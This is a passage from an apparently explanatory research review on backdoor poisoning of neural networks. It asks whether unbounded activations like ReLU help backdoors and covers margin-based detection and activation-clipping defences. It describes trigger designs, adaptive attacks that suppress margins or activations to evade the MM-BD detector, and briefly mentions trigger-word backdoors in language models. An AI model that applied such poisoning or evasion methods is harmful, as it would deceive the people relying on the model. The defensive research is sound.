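which also goes from almost −6 to almost 6. Its output never exceeds 1 in size, and the weights supply the rest.

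In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) explain why this works with a formula for the gradient with respect to a pixel. The formula multiplies the weights along each path through the network by the slopes of the activation functions. It does not include the maximum output of a neuron, and tanh has the same maximum slope as ReLU. Chan and Ong also suggest that neurons devoted to the trigger need unusually large weights to override the neurons that recognize the true class. A network with bounded activation functions could also learn such weights, although saturated neurons would make this harder.

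A network can also spread the change over many neurons. A rise of 10 in m could come from one neuron with a weight of 0.1 whose output rises by 100, or from 1,000 neurons with the same weight whose outputs each rise by 0.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chessboard trigger works the second way.

In ordinary classification, m also changes by more than 2τ between a clean image of one class and a clean image of the other if the network classifies both with a margin above τ. A backdoor produces this change over a much shorter distance. For τ = 5, an average slope of just over 1 is enough between clean images that are 10 apart, whereas a trigger of length 0.5 needs an average slope of more than 20. The inequality therefore shows that the network must be steep in the direction of the trigger, but not that the target class must reach an unusually large margin.

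An earlier derivation in *MM-BD* concerns the size of the margin. It uses a linear model with no activation function or constant terms, in which the trigger alone raises the target's logit at least 2τ above that of any class whose images the attacker poisoned. Wang and colleagues compare this with the lower bound of τ on the margins of clean training images. But a higher lower bound does not prove a higher maximum, since the margins of clean classes may be far above their lower bound. In the same model, doubling the brightness of a clean training image doubles its margin to at least 2τ, and the brighter image is still valid if no pixel was above half the maximum.

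In the rest of the 2023 appendix, Wang and colleagues argue that activation clipping can stop a backdoor. To first order, the triggered image's m is at most its clean value, plus the trigger's length ‖δ‖ times the length of the target logit's gradient, minus the trigger's effect on the source logit. For example, if the clean value is −6 and a trigger of length 0.5 does not affect the source logit, m stays negative and the trigger fails when clipping shortens the target logit's gradient to below 12. Wang and colleagues say only that clipping *may* reduce the gradient enough.

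The argument for clipping is more plausible than the general claim about ReLU, because the defender sets the ceilings after the weights are fixed, whereas a network trained with a bounded activation function can adapt its weights to the ceiling from the start. An attacker who controls training can also adapt the weights to clipping. Wang and colleagues found that such a backdoor partly survived, though the network was less accurate on clean inputs.

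### Where the proof for deep networks uses ReLU

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* gives the most rigorous version of the training argument. The proof is based on how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying an input by r multiplies the signals in every layer by r. The poisoned example's effect on its own score therefore grows with r², while a clean example's effect on that score grows only with r, as in the linear proof.

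A very wide ReLU layer with random weights halves the squared length of every input, because about half of the neurons output zero. If one input is ten times as long as another, its output is therefore also about ten times as long. Bounded neurons would eventually reduce this difference, but perhaps not in networks as wide as the theorem requires. With the proof's starting weights, an input of length 100 gives each neuron in a layer of a million a weighted sum of about 0.1. Tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997, so the bound would have little effect at that width.

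ReLU appears again in the step that turns the learned example x_p into a trigger. For any positive α, a ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(αx) = αf(x). Suppose x_p has a score of at least 0.9, no clean input x is longer than R, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance near x_p. For a large enough α,

f(x + αx_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α) ≥ 0.9α − LR

With L = 2 and R = 1, the score is positive once α exceeds about 2.2, as long as x/α stays within the region where L applies.

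This step uses ReLU's exact scaling, a stronger property than being unbounded. LeakyReLU also has this property, but GELU does not, even though it is unbounded. Doubling the sum from 1 to 2 raises GELU's output from 0.84 to 1.95, which is more than double.

A strong trigger can also override clean features in a tanh network by saturating its neurons. Suppose a clean image gives a neuron a sum of −2 or +2 and the trigger adds 10. The neuron's output is then close to 1 in both cases, so it carries almost no information about the clean image. If the trigger saturates the whole first layer, the network gives nearly the same answer for every triggered input. The proof does not cover tanh networks, so it does not show whether they would need more poison.

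## Measurements of activations and margins inside poisoned networks

If a backdoor depends on very large signals, a backdoored network should contain them. Researchers have looked for them in output margins and in the activations of hidden neurons. Most backdoors they examined came with unusually large margins, and patch triggers also produced large activations. But one faint trigger works almost perfectly while barely raising activations above normal.

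### The maximum margin of each class

Wang and colleagues designed *MM-BD* to test a trained classifier for a backdoor without training data or clean images. For each class, it searches for the largest margin that any valid image can produce. It starts from an image of random pixels and changes them in small steps that raise the margin, keeping every pixel within its valid range. It does this from 30 random starting images and keeps the largest margin. The resulting image does not have to contain the trigger or look like anything recognizable.

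The second step tests whether one class stands out. The program sets aside the class with the largest value, r_max, and fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the values of the other classes. With K classes, it then computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

where H(r_max) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r_max. If p is under 0.05, the program reports a backdoor and names that class as the target. With ten classes, r_max has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution.

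Wang and colleagues argue that training on poisoned images raises the target class's logit and lowers the others, because every poisoned image carries the same trigger, whereas images in an ordinary class, such as birds, differ in species, angle and lighting. In a network with a one-pixel backdoor and the target class "deer", they searched for the image with the largest deer logit. The other classes' logits for that image were much lower than in an unpoisoned network, although the search maximized only the deer logit.

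The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks in which *MM-BD* detected the backdoor and identified the right target class. A source class is one whose images the attacker stamped with the trigger. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the traffic signs are German. Figures with an asterisk come from 10 networks, and all others come from 30.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
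|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard over the whole image | 87 | 90 | 60* | 73 |
| One altered pixel | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise patch | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100* |
| Single-color patch | 77 | 100 | 90 | 87 |
| Blended patch | 87 | 100 | 100* | 100 |

*MM-BD* also found the backdoor in all ten poisoned networks that recognized spoken commands, with no false alarms among ten clean ones. For point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space, it found seven of ten backdoors and raised two false alarms among ten clean networks.

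The threshold should produce false alarms in 5% of clean networks, but the actual rate was 13% on CIFAR-10, 10% on traffic signs and 0% on CIFAR-100. With ten classes, the program has only nine values from which to estimate what is normal. A threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 and still caught 82% of the backdoors.

Weak backdoors were harder to find. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and tested ten networks at each rate.

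| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The lowest detection rate is about what false alarms alone would produce. An unusual margin is therefore a sign that the network has learned the trigger well, not merely that someone has poisoned the data.

A backdoor does not need a margin of any particular size. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored networks with a method that caps each example's gradient and adds noise. All the classes had much smaller margins than usual, but the target class's margin still stood out from the others in all five networks, and the backdoor worked on 88% of triggered images.

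### Margins and backdoors can come apart

A clean network can have an outlying margin too. When Wang and colleagues gave one CIFAR-10 class many more training images than the others, *MM-BD* flagged the network when the imbalance was severe. They also trained a clean network with a loss term that rewarded a large maximum margin for one class. It classified 91.4% of test images correctly, about as many as an ordinary network, but *MM-BD* flagged it with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. Class imbalance doesn't explain the main results, because a backdoored network trained with equal class sizes still had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

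An attacker who controls training can keep the target class's margin from standing out. One attack further trained a backdoored network while penalizing the target class's maximum margin. With a strong enough penalty, *MM-BD* no longer found the backdoor, though attack success and clean accuracy fell somewhat. A second version also raised the margins of the other classes. Its backdoor worked 96% of the time, clean accuracy was 88.75%, and the p-value was 0.34, far above the level below which *MM-BD* flags a network. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 passes of ordinary training. Someone who can only contribute images to a dataset could not run this attack.

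### Activations under a patch trigger

The margin is measured at the output, so a large margin does not show what individual neurons do. In their 2023 paper on improved clipping, Wang and colleagues plotted the largest activation in each feature map of backdoored networks, for clean and triggered images. A feature map is the grid of activations that a filter in a convolutional network produces as it scans the whole image, with one activation per position.

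When the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel noise patch, many maps reached much higher values on triggered images than on clean ones. Some maps had large values on both, so the network used some of the same maps to process clean images and the trigger.

Wang and colleagues replaced every ReLU in a ResNet-18 with a LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs. The patch backdoor worked on 99.98% of triggered images. In the first layer, the trigger raised the highest activations and lowered the lowest ones, though an ordinary ReLU would hide the decrease.

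These plots compare two kinds of image in the same backdoored network. A patch of random noise has sharp contrasts, which might strongly activate some filters even in a network that was never trained on the trigger. To separate the effect of training from that of the patch, researchers also have to run triggered images through an unpoisoned network.

In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues at Rutgers University compared the weighted sums that enter the activation functions of a clean and a backdoored ResNet-18. In the backdoored network, triggered images pushed the sums of the backdoor's neurons above zero, where ReLU is active. Clean images did not do this, and neither kind of image did so in the clean network. This is better evidence that poisoning changed the neurons, but the researchers used a training method that confines the backdoor to chosen neurons, and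 ordinary poisoning might spread it more widely. The researchers also found higher activations on triggered images in two other network designs and in several later layers of ResNet-18.

### The chessboard exception

On CIFAR-10, the faint chessboard trigger worked on 99.9% of the images containing it, but the 2023 plots show activations only slightly higher than those for clean images. This result is the main counterexample to the claim that a backdoor needs abnormally large activations.

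A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, and its 27 weights all have magnitude 0.2, with signs that match the trigger's changes. The chessboard changes at most 15 of the 27 inputs, each by 3/255 (about 0.012), so the neuron's sum rises by about 0.035. A noise patch that changes all 27 inputs by 0.3 would raise it by 1.6, or 46 times as much. But the chessboard has a similar effect at all 1,024 positions in the image, and later layers can add up these small changes. A plot of the largest value in each map shows a strong response at one position much more clearly than a weak response at all of them.

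A second measurement in *MM-BD* fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues calculated two ceilings for each first-layer filter, one just high enough for the network to classify clean images and one just high enough for the backdoor to work. With the noise patch, some filters needed much higher ceilings for the backdoor than for clean images. The two sets of ceilings were much closer together with the chessboard, which is also why that backdoor is hard to repair by clipping.

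*MM-BD* detected 87% to 90% of the chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10, so the networks still learned a large output margin. However, each chessboard network had 2,000 poisoned images, compared with 500 for the noise patch. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers to make every attack succeed and did not look for the minimum, so it is unclear whether a backdoor with small activations needs more poisoned images.

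Even a patch backdoor can work when training penalizes high activations. In the 2023 paper, an attacker who controlled training added a penalty whenever a triggered image raised a neuron's activation above a ceiling learned from clean images. The backdoor still worked every time in the undefended network, but clean accuracy fell from 90.0% with the weakest penalty to 77.8% with the strongest. The attacker had added a poisoned copy of every training image outside the target class, so the attack was far from minimal. The penalty discourages large activations but doesn't rule them out.

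### Linearity and large weights

*Training with More Confidence* attributes backdoors to linearity rather than to size. When a trigger replaces fixed pixels with fixed values, all triggered images lie on a flat slice of the space of possible images. The paper proves that if a trigger always works and no other trigger does, it corresponds to exactly one such slice. The proof doesn't use the activation function, so the result also applies to tanh networks. The link to ReLU comes from the measured sums. A ReLU neuron behaves like a linear function as long as its sum stays above zero, whether that sum is 0.1 or 100, and the researchers think this helps the network give the whole slice one label.

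In the same paper, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on undefended networks with each of five activation functions. ReLU and LeakyReLU consist of straight pieces, while ELU, Tanhshrink and Softplus are curved. The attack therefore does not require exactly linear pieces, although the researchers suspect that trained networks mostly use the nearly straight parts of the curved functions. All five functions are unbounded, so the comparison did not test bounded ones.

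Chan and Ong support their suggestion about large weights only with an intuition and a worked example with three neurons. In full-sized networks, they measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. They collected these gradients for all images labeled as the target class and extracted the main direction in which they varied. The result resembled the trigger, both for a faint picture laid over the whole image and for a single altered pixel. It did not when they used only clean images. This shows that the output is sensitive to the trigger, but that sensitivity could come from many ordinary weights or from a few large ones.

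Cinà and colleagues measured weights, but only in models simpler than neural networks. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor. A support vector machine with a flexible enough decision boundary learned the backdoor without this growth.

### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues also measured how readily a model learns a backdoor. They plotted the loss on triggered test images as they raised β, the weight of the poisoned examples in training. A steep drop in loss near β = 0 means that the model learns the backdoor easily.

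More poisoned examples and larger or more visible triggers made the curves steeper, while a stronger penalty on large weights flattened them. Some settings of the simpler models gave high accuracy on clean images, but the backdoor mostly failed. Fewer settings had this result when the triggers were larger.

Cinà and colleagues then fine-tuned two standard networks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

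| Network | Epochs | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7 | 95.1 |

The paper reports the slopes of the learning curves on a compressed scale, but they can be converted back into changes in loss. At a 5% poisoning rate, giving the poisoned examples 1% of their normal weight lowered the loss on triggered images by about 1.4 in ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, compared with 6.5 at full weight. In ResNet-50 after 50 epochs, 1% weight lowered the loss by about 8, compared with 10 at full weight.

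Both networks use ReLU, so unboundedness cannot explain why the success rate at 5% poison is nearly twice as high in the last row of the table as in the first.

### Why large activations do not identify the cause

All the neural networks in these measurements had unbounded activation functions, so a correlation between backdoors and large activations among them cannot show whether a network with bounded ones would have been harder to poison.

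The activation plots would also look different for a bounded network, even if it were just as vulnerable. Suppose a trigger raises a neuron's weighted sum from 2 to 20. A ReLU neuron's output rises tenfold, while a tanh neuron's output rises only from 0.96 to almost 1. Even if the trigger worked every time in both networks, the plots would show a large anomaly only in the ReLU network.

Large activations may be a result of learning the backdoor rather than a condition for it. Training strengthens signals that lower the loss, and a trigger that always appears with the same label is a very useful one. In a ReLU network, this can make a few neurons produce large outputs, but the chessboard suggests it does not have to.

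None of these measurements comes from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so they don't show whether the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents involve large activations. *MM-BD*'s search might not transfer easily to text, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

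## Experiments that cap activations after training

Limiting a network's large activations should disable a backdoor that depends on them, but not one that they merely accompany. Wang and colleagues provided a test of this dependence with activation clipping, which they developed to repair a network without access to its training data. Intervening in this way gives better evidence about causes than measuring activations does, though only for networks that have already learned a backdoor.

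### How the ceilings work

Clipping replaces a neuron's output h with min(h, z), where z is the neuron's ceiling, and leaves all weights unchanged. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 2 for a clean image and 20 when the image carries a trigger, and its weight on the target class's logit is 0.5. The trigger then raises that logit by 0.5 × (20 − 2) = 9. If the target class trailed the true class by 7 on the clean image, it now leads by 2. With a ceiling of 3, the trigger can raise the neuron's output only from 2 to 3, which raises the logit by 0.5, so the target class still trails by 6.5. The ceiling doesn't affect the clean image, because the neuron's output of 2 is below it.

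The defender has to choose the ceilings without knowing the trigger. A ceiling of 18 would leave this backdoor working, while a ceiling of 1 would disrupt the neuron's normal function. Wang and colleagues therefore learn the ceilings by gradient descent on a few clean images, changing nothing else in the network. In a convolutional network, all positions in a feature map share one ceiling.

Their first method, MM-BM, minimizes

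average of (clipped logit − original logit)² + λ × total size of the ceilings

The first term keeps the network's logits on clean images close to what they were, and the second pushes the ceilings down. The ceilings start too high to have any effect. After each step, the program checks the clipped network's accuracy on the clean images. If accuracy is at least 95%, the program raises λ to push the ceilings lower; otherwise, it reduces λ. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues capped only three layers of a ResNet-18.

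*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the second term because it does not account for how large each layer's activations usually are. Lowering a layer's ceilings by a given amount reduces the penalty equally whether its activations normally reach 50 or 2.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced that term in a second method, MMAC, which minimizes

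average of (clipped logit − original logit)² + λ × average maximum margin

MMAC alternates between two steps. For each class, it searches for images with very large margins, much as the *MM-BD* detector does, and then it adjusts the ceilings to shrink those margins. MMAC penalizes the margins directly, whereas MM-BM penalizes a high ceiling even on a feature map that hardly affects any margin. MMAC treats all classes alike, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or whether there is a backdoor.

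A third method, MMDF, runs the original network and the MMAC-clipped one side by side. For each input, it takes the class the original network predicts and subtracts that class's margin in the clipped network from its margin in the original. MMDF flags the input if this difference is larger than 99.5% of those expected for clean images. Unflagged inputs keep the original network's prediction. For a flagged input, the defender can reject the input or use the clipped network's top class other than the one the original network predicted.

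### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives attack success rates in percent for all three methods with 50 clean images per class. The warping attack bends the image slightly, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Blended patch | 95.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Warping | 96.3 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
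| Input-aware | 94.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Clean-label | 94.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Chessboard | 99.3 | 81.8 | 26.2 | 0.5 |

Clipping almost disabled the patch backdoor. The network classified 86.5% of triggered images correctly after MM-BM and 83.6% after MMAC, compared with 0.6% before. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the original *MM-BD* paper did not report accuracy on triggered images. Without it, a low attack success rate could just mean that triggered images are assigned to another wrong class.

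The ceilings also lowered accuracy on clean images in networks without a backdoor, from 91.4% to 88.7% with MM-BM, 87.5% with MMAC and 89.0% with MMDF. MMAC raised the error rate by almost half, so its ceilings must also limit activations that the network uses to classify clean images.

MMDF should flag only about 0.5% of clean images. But an unflagged image keeps its original answer, so a drop of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy means that MMDF flagged at least 2.4% of the clean images. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives an imprecise threshold.

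Clipping was far less effective against the chessboard backdoor, which barely raises activations above their clean level. Results varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 26 percentage points for MM-BM and 36 for MMAC. In the earlier experiments with MM-BM, the chessboard still worked over 99% of the time when the defender had 20 clean images per class, and 53% to 55% of the time with 500. I-BAU, which retrains the weights instead of clipping activations, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.2%.

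MMDF's 0.5% rate on the chessboard mainly shows that it recognized the triggered images, because a flagged image cannot receive the original network's answer. The low rate does not mean that clipping removed the backdoor, and MMDF classified only 67.4% of the triggered images correctly. An image is flagged only if it loses an unusual amount of margin under clipping, so the capped activations must carry part of the chessboard's signal, even in images that the clipped network still assigns to the target class.

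MMAC worked much better against the same chessboard pattern in a different attack. It reduced the success rate from 89.6% to 2.4% when the pattern made the network classify images of every class as the next class, but only from 99.7% to 58.0% when the pattern made it classify images of one class as a single target class. The trigger's faintness therefore can't be the only reason it resists clipping, and how the network learns to use the trigger must matter too.

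### Other networks and datasets

Clipping doesn't need ReLU's fixed lower limit of zero. For the LeakyReLU network, Wang and colleagues learned a lower and an upper bound for each feature map. MMAC reduced the patch attack's success rate from almost 100% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.2%. MMDF reduced the success rate to 0.01%, and clean accuracy fell to 90.1%.

The experiments on other datasets used five clean images per class and five trained networks for each attack. The next table gives success rates and clean accuracy in percent.

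| Dataset and trigger | Success, no defence | Success, MMAC | Success, MMDF | Clean accuracy before and after MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, patch | 100.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 → 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100, chessboard | 97.2 | 26.6 | 6.9 | 65.3 → 61.8 |
| TinyImageNet, patch | 97.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 59.0 → 58.4 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 95.0 → 91.4 |
| Traffic signs, chessboard | 99.9 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 95.0 → 90.5 |

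MM-BM was less effective when the trigger was a single altered pixel. In the original experiments, that trigger still worked 13.5% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 26.8% of the time on traffic signs after clipping.

MM-BM takes about 25 seconds to process a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor. MMAC takes about 274 seconds because it has to keep searching for large margins. MMAC is still much faster than training, taking 261 seconds on a ResNet-32 that originally took 1,518 seconds to train.

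### Attackers who control training

Penalizing high activations during training weakened clipping as a defense. With the strongest penalty, the patch backdoor still worked on 53.1% of triggered images after MMAC clipped the activations, but the penalty had already cut clean accuracy to 77.8%, low enough to make an owner suspicious. In the same test, MMDF held the backdoor's success rate to 2.3%.

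Wang and colleagues also applied MM-BM to networks whose attacker had suppressed the target class's maximum margin to evade the detector MM-BD. On average, clipping reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% and left clean accuracy at 85.8%. It worked even on networks that MM-BD had missed. A backdoor can therefore depend on activations above the ceilings without producing an outlying output margin.

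### Tests by other researchers

MM-BM finished second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition, but an independent comparison was less favorable. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) tested it on another version of ResNet-18 in *PAD-FT*. Their "blended" trigger is a whole picture laid faintly over the image. The table gives success rates in percent before and after clipping.

| Dataset and trigger | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
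|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 89.5 → 11.3 | 93.8 → 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 99.3 → 10.1 | 99.8 → 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 100.0 → 13.3 | 96.9 → 20.2 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 69.3 → 0.2 | 86.0 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, blended picture | 98.7 → 0.1 | 99.4 → 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, warping | 99.9 → 0.4 | 100.0 → 0.7 |

Clipping again weakened every backdoor substantially, but on CIFAR-10 the patch still worked on 11% to 28% of triggered images, compared with 1.5% in Wang and colleagues' test. Clean accuracy also fell further, by 4.5 to 12.8 percentage points across the twelve tests. The larger amount of poison is one likely reason for the higher success rates. *MM-BD*'s patch attack on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisoned images, about 1% of the training set, and all three triggers in the Kyushu test worked more often after clipping at 10% poisoning than at 5%. The amount of poison doesn't explain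 why clipping worked so well on CIFAR-100 at the same rates.

Clipping weakened the blended-picture trigger about as much as it weakened the patch trigger, even though the blended picture, like the chessboard, covers the whole image. Covering every pixel is therefore not enough to make a trigger resist clipping.

Xu and colleagues also built a variant for defenders who have the poisoned training set but no separate clean images. It learns the ceilings from the 2,500 training images that the network fits best, assuming that most of them are clean. Averaged over the six CIFAR-10 tests, the attack success rate was about 19% with this variant, and retraining the last layer reduced it to 8%. Evidently, part of the backdoor's signal had stayed below the ceilings and reached the last layer.

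Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments on sixteen repair methods, including clipping, and found that most of the newer methods did not improve substantially on two older ones.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells. Their neurons either fire or stay silent, so they have no continuous activation to cap. For its comparison of defences, *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) changed MM-BM to limit weights instead. These networks still need backdoor defences, which suggests that a neuron can take part in a backdoor without an unbounded output, although a spiking neuron can send a stronger signal by firing more often.

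*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes a defense for language models that clamps features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, a rare trigger word made the model give the attacker's label to every news article in the test. Clamping cut this to 0.6% of articles, while accuracy on articles without the trigger went from 93.0% to 94.0%. In a different task, clamping reduced the success rate of the same type of trigger from 73.8% to 9.1%. These results show that the backdoor depended on the model's internal features, but they don't show that those features were unusually large.

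### Class imbalance and over-training

Wang and colleagues claim that backdoors are a form of overfitting. If so, clipping should also help with unintended overfitting. They tested this in their second 2023 paper, using networks trained on far more examples of some classes than of others. Such networks tend to favor the common classes.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest, MMAC lowered test accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%. MMAC preserves the logits on clean images, but in a network trained on imbalanced data those logits are biased. The researchers therefore developed MMOM, which still changes only the activation caps but replaces the first term of MMAC's objective with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a small, balanced set of labeled images.

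The table gives test accuracy in percent before and after MMOM. In a "gradual" imbalance, the classes range from common to rare, while in a "two-level" one, half the classes are common and half are rare.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, 100 to 1 | 73.4 → 81.0 | 40.9 → 41.4 |
| Gradual, 10 to 1 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 59.2 → 59.6 |
| Two-level, 100 to 1 | 67.9 → 77.4 | 39.2 → 37.1 |
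| Two-level, 10 to 1 | 86.1 → 88.2 | 53.1 → 54.5 |
| Balanced | 93.2 → 93.1 | 69.6 → 69.4 |

MMOM made results worse in one case, where each rare class in CIFAR-100 had only five training images. The network got almost none of the rare classes' test images right. Activation ceilings cannot supply features that a network never learned, but they lowered its accuracy on the common classes.

Over-training made the bias worse. When Wang and colleagues trained on the first CIFAR-10 set for 1,000 epochs instead of 200, overall accuracy rose slightly to 75.1%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%.

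Clipping can help with both data poisoning and class imbalance, but this doesn't establish that large activations cause the harm in both cases. Wang and colleagues also ran MMOM on CIFAR-10 with λ set to zero, which removed the penalty on large margins. Accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 80.8% at the best setting. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the ceilings to balanced, labeled images, which is a form of retraining with very few adjustable parameters. A method that corrects for the imbalance during training reached 82.5%, and adding MMOM to it didn't improve accuracy further.

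### What clipping proves about unboundedness

Capping activations at certain levels disables many patch backdoors in trained ReLU networks. The caps do not change the weights, so the network cannot have unlearned the trigger. These experiments are the best evidence so far that large activations help such backdoors work.

It is less clear whether clipping works because it removes abnormally large values. Clean accuracy falls, so the ceilings must also limit normal values, and Dunnett and colleagues point out that *MM-BD* does not show how much the ceilings cut a triggered image's activations in each layer. A useful control would shrink all activations until clean accuracy fell by the same amount, then test whether the backdoor survived.

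*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) also does not start from the idea of a ceiling. It treats the problem as a shift in the distribution of activations when a trigger is present. Undoing the shift with simple transformations restores the correct answers without changing the trained weights. Such a shift can involve many moderate changes instead of a few extreme ones, which would fit the chessboard better.

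Even if clipping works exactly as Wang and colleagues propose, a network trained with bounded activations might not be harder to poison, because training can adapt the weights to the bound. In the example at the start of this section, a network trained with the ceiling of 3 could still raise the target's logit by 9, using either 18 neurons that each go from 2 to 3 with a weight of 0.5 or one neuron that does so with a weight of 9.

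Wang and colleagues mention that a defender could also clip sigmoid neurons, whose output never exceeds 1, but their published tests cover only ReLU and LeakyReLU. If a ceiling of, for example, 0.6 disabled a backdoor in a sigmoid network, that would show that clipping can work without unbounded activations.

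## Experiments that train with bounded activations

Clipping activations in a trained network cannot show the effect of training with bounded activations from the start. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks on the same poisoned images, some with ReLU and some with a bounded function, and gradually reduce the number of poisoned images to see which networks stop learning the backdoor first. The closest experiment is a small comparison in *UNIT* (2024), which is too coarse to settle the question.

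### Backdoors in tanh and sigmoid networks

*UNIT* mainly presents a repair method that estimates each neuron's normal range and reduces activations above it. As a side test, it plants the BadNets patch backdoor in image classifiers with different activation functions. The paper's standard poisoning rate is 10%. The results are in percent.

| Activation function | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
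|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100.00 | 94.82 |
| Tanh | 99.98 | 90.95 |
| Sigmoid | 99.80 | 80.43 |

The sigmoid network misclassified about one clean image in five but learned the trigger almost perfectly, so a patch backdoor does not need unbounded activations.

The comparison provides much less evidence about whether ReLU makes poisoning *easier*, because at 10% poison the attack is already close to its maximum success rate in all three networks. The noise patch in Wang and colleagues' clipping experiments worked 99.4% of the time in ReLU networks with only about 1% poison. If a ReLU network needed 50 poisoned images to learn a trigger and a tanh network needed 500, a test with several thousand would not reveal tanh's large advantage.

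Other comparisons of activation functions under backdoor attacks leave out the bounded ones. Wang and colleagues at Rutgers tested five functions, all unbounded. *APEX* (2026) compares three unbounded functions, ReLU, LeakyReLU and GELU, by adding random noise to the activations of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. With enough noise, all three kinds of network predicted the target class almost every time.

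### Corrupted inputs and corrupted labels

A bound makes a clear difference when the bad data are extreme enough. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (Werner, 2022) compared the logistic function (sigmoid) with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth and unbounded approximation of ReLU. The networks were small and predicted a number rather than a class. Clean inputs were random values centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Werner replaced the inputs of 10%, 25% or 40% of the training examples with values centered on 10, 100 or 1,000, and in separate runs did the same to the labels.

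Corrupted inputs usually raised the logistic networks' test error only slightly. With softplus, the error became large and fewer networks finished training. Corrupted labels harmed both kinds of network.

As in the one-neuron calculation, the gradient for an output weight is the prediction error times the neuron's activation. The logistic function limits the activation but not the error, which is about 1,000 for a label of 1,000 regardless of the activation. Werner proves that under squared loss a single sufficiently extreme label can make the weights arbitrarily large, whatever activation function the hidden layers use. In some settings, logistic networks trained with squared loss had more than a million times the test error of networks trained with losses that limit or ignore outliers.

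These experiments also qualify the point about adaptive optimizers. Werner trained using only the sign of the average gradient, because ordinary gradient descent failed on the largest outliers. An extreme input still did damage, presumably because one very large gradient can determine the sign of the average. Ignoring the gradient's size after averaging is therefore not enough to remove the advantage of an extreme example.

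In image classifiers, the fixed pixel range and cross-entropy loss largely rule out both extremes. Werner's outliers were also random and raised the overall error, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses examples carefully and wants clean accuracy to stay high. The study supports the idea that bounded neurons limit the effect of extreme inputs, but it doesn't show that they would stop a backdoor triggered by a small patch.

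### Tempered sigmoids in private training

In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) studied a training procedure that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The procedure clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, averages the gradients and adds random noise. It can also serve as a defence against poisoning. Papernot and colleagues argued that ReLU suits this procedure badly because large activations produce large gradients, and clipping them discards information.

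They replaced ReLU with the tempered sigmoid

φ(x) = s / (1 + e⁻ᵀˣ) − o

where s sets the height of the curve, T its steepness and o its vertical position. With s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1, this is exactly tanh, which was close to the best choice on their datasets.

Bounding the activations limits part of the gradient. The MNIST network has 32 neurons in the layer before the output. With tanh, the norm of that layer's output vector is at most √32. Under cross-entropy loss, the norm of the error vector for the ten classes is at most √2. The gradient for the weights between the two layers is the outer product of these vectors, so its norm is at most √2 × √32 = 8. With ReLU, this gradient has no fixed limit.

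The table gives test accuracy in percent. FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | ReLU, private | Tanh, private | ReLU, ordinary | Tanh, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
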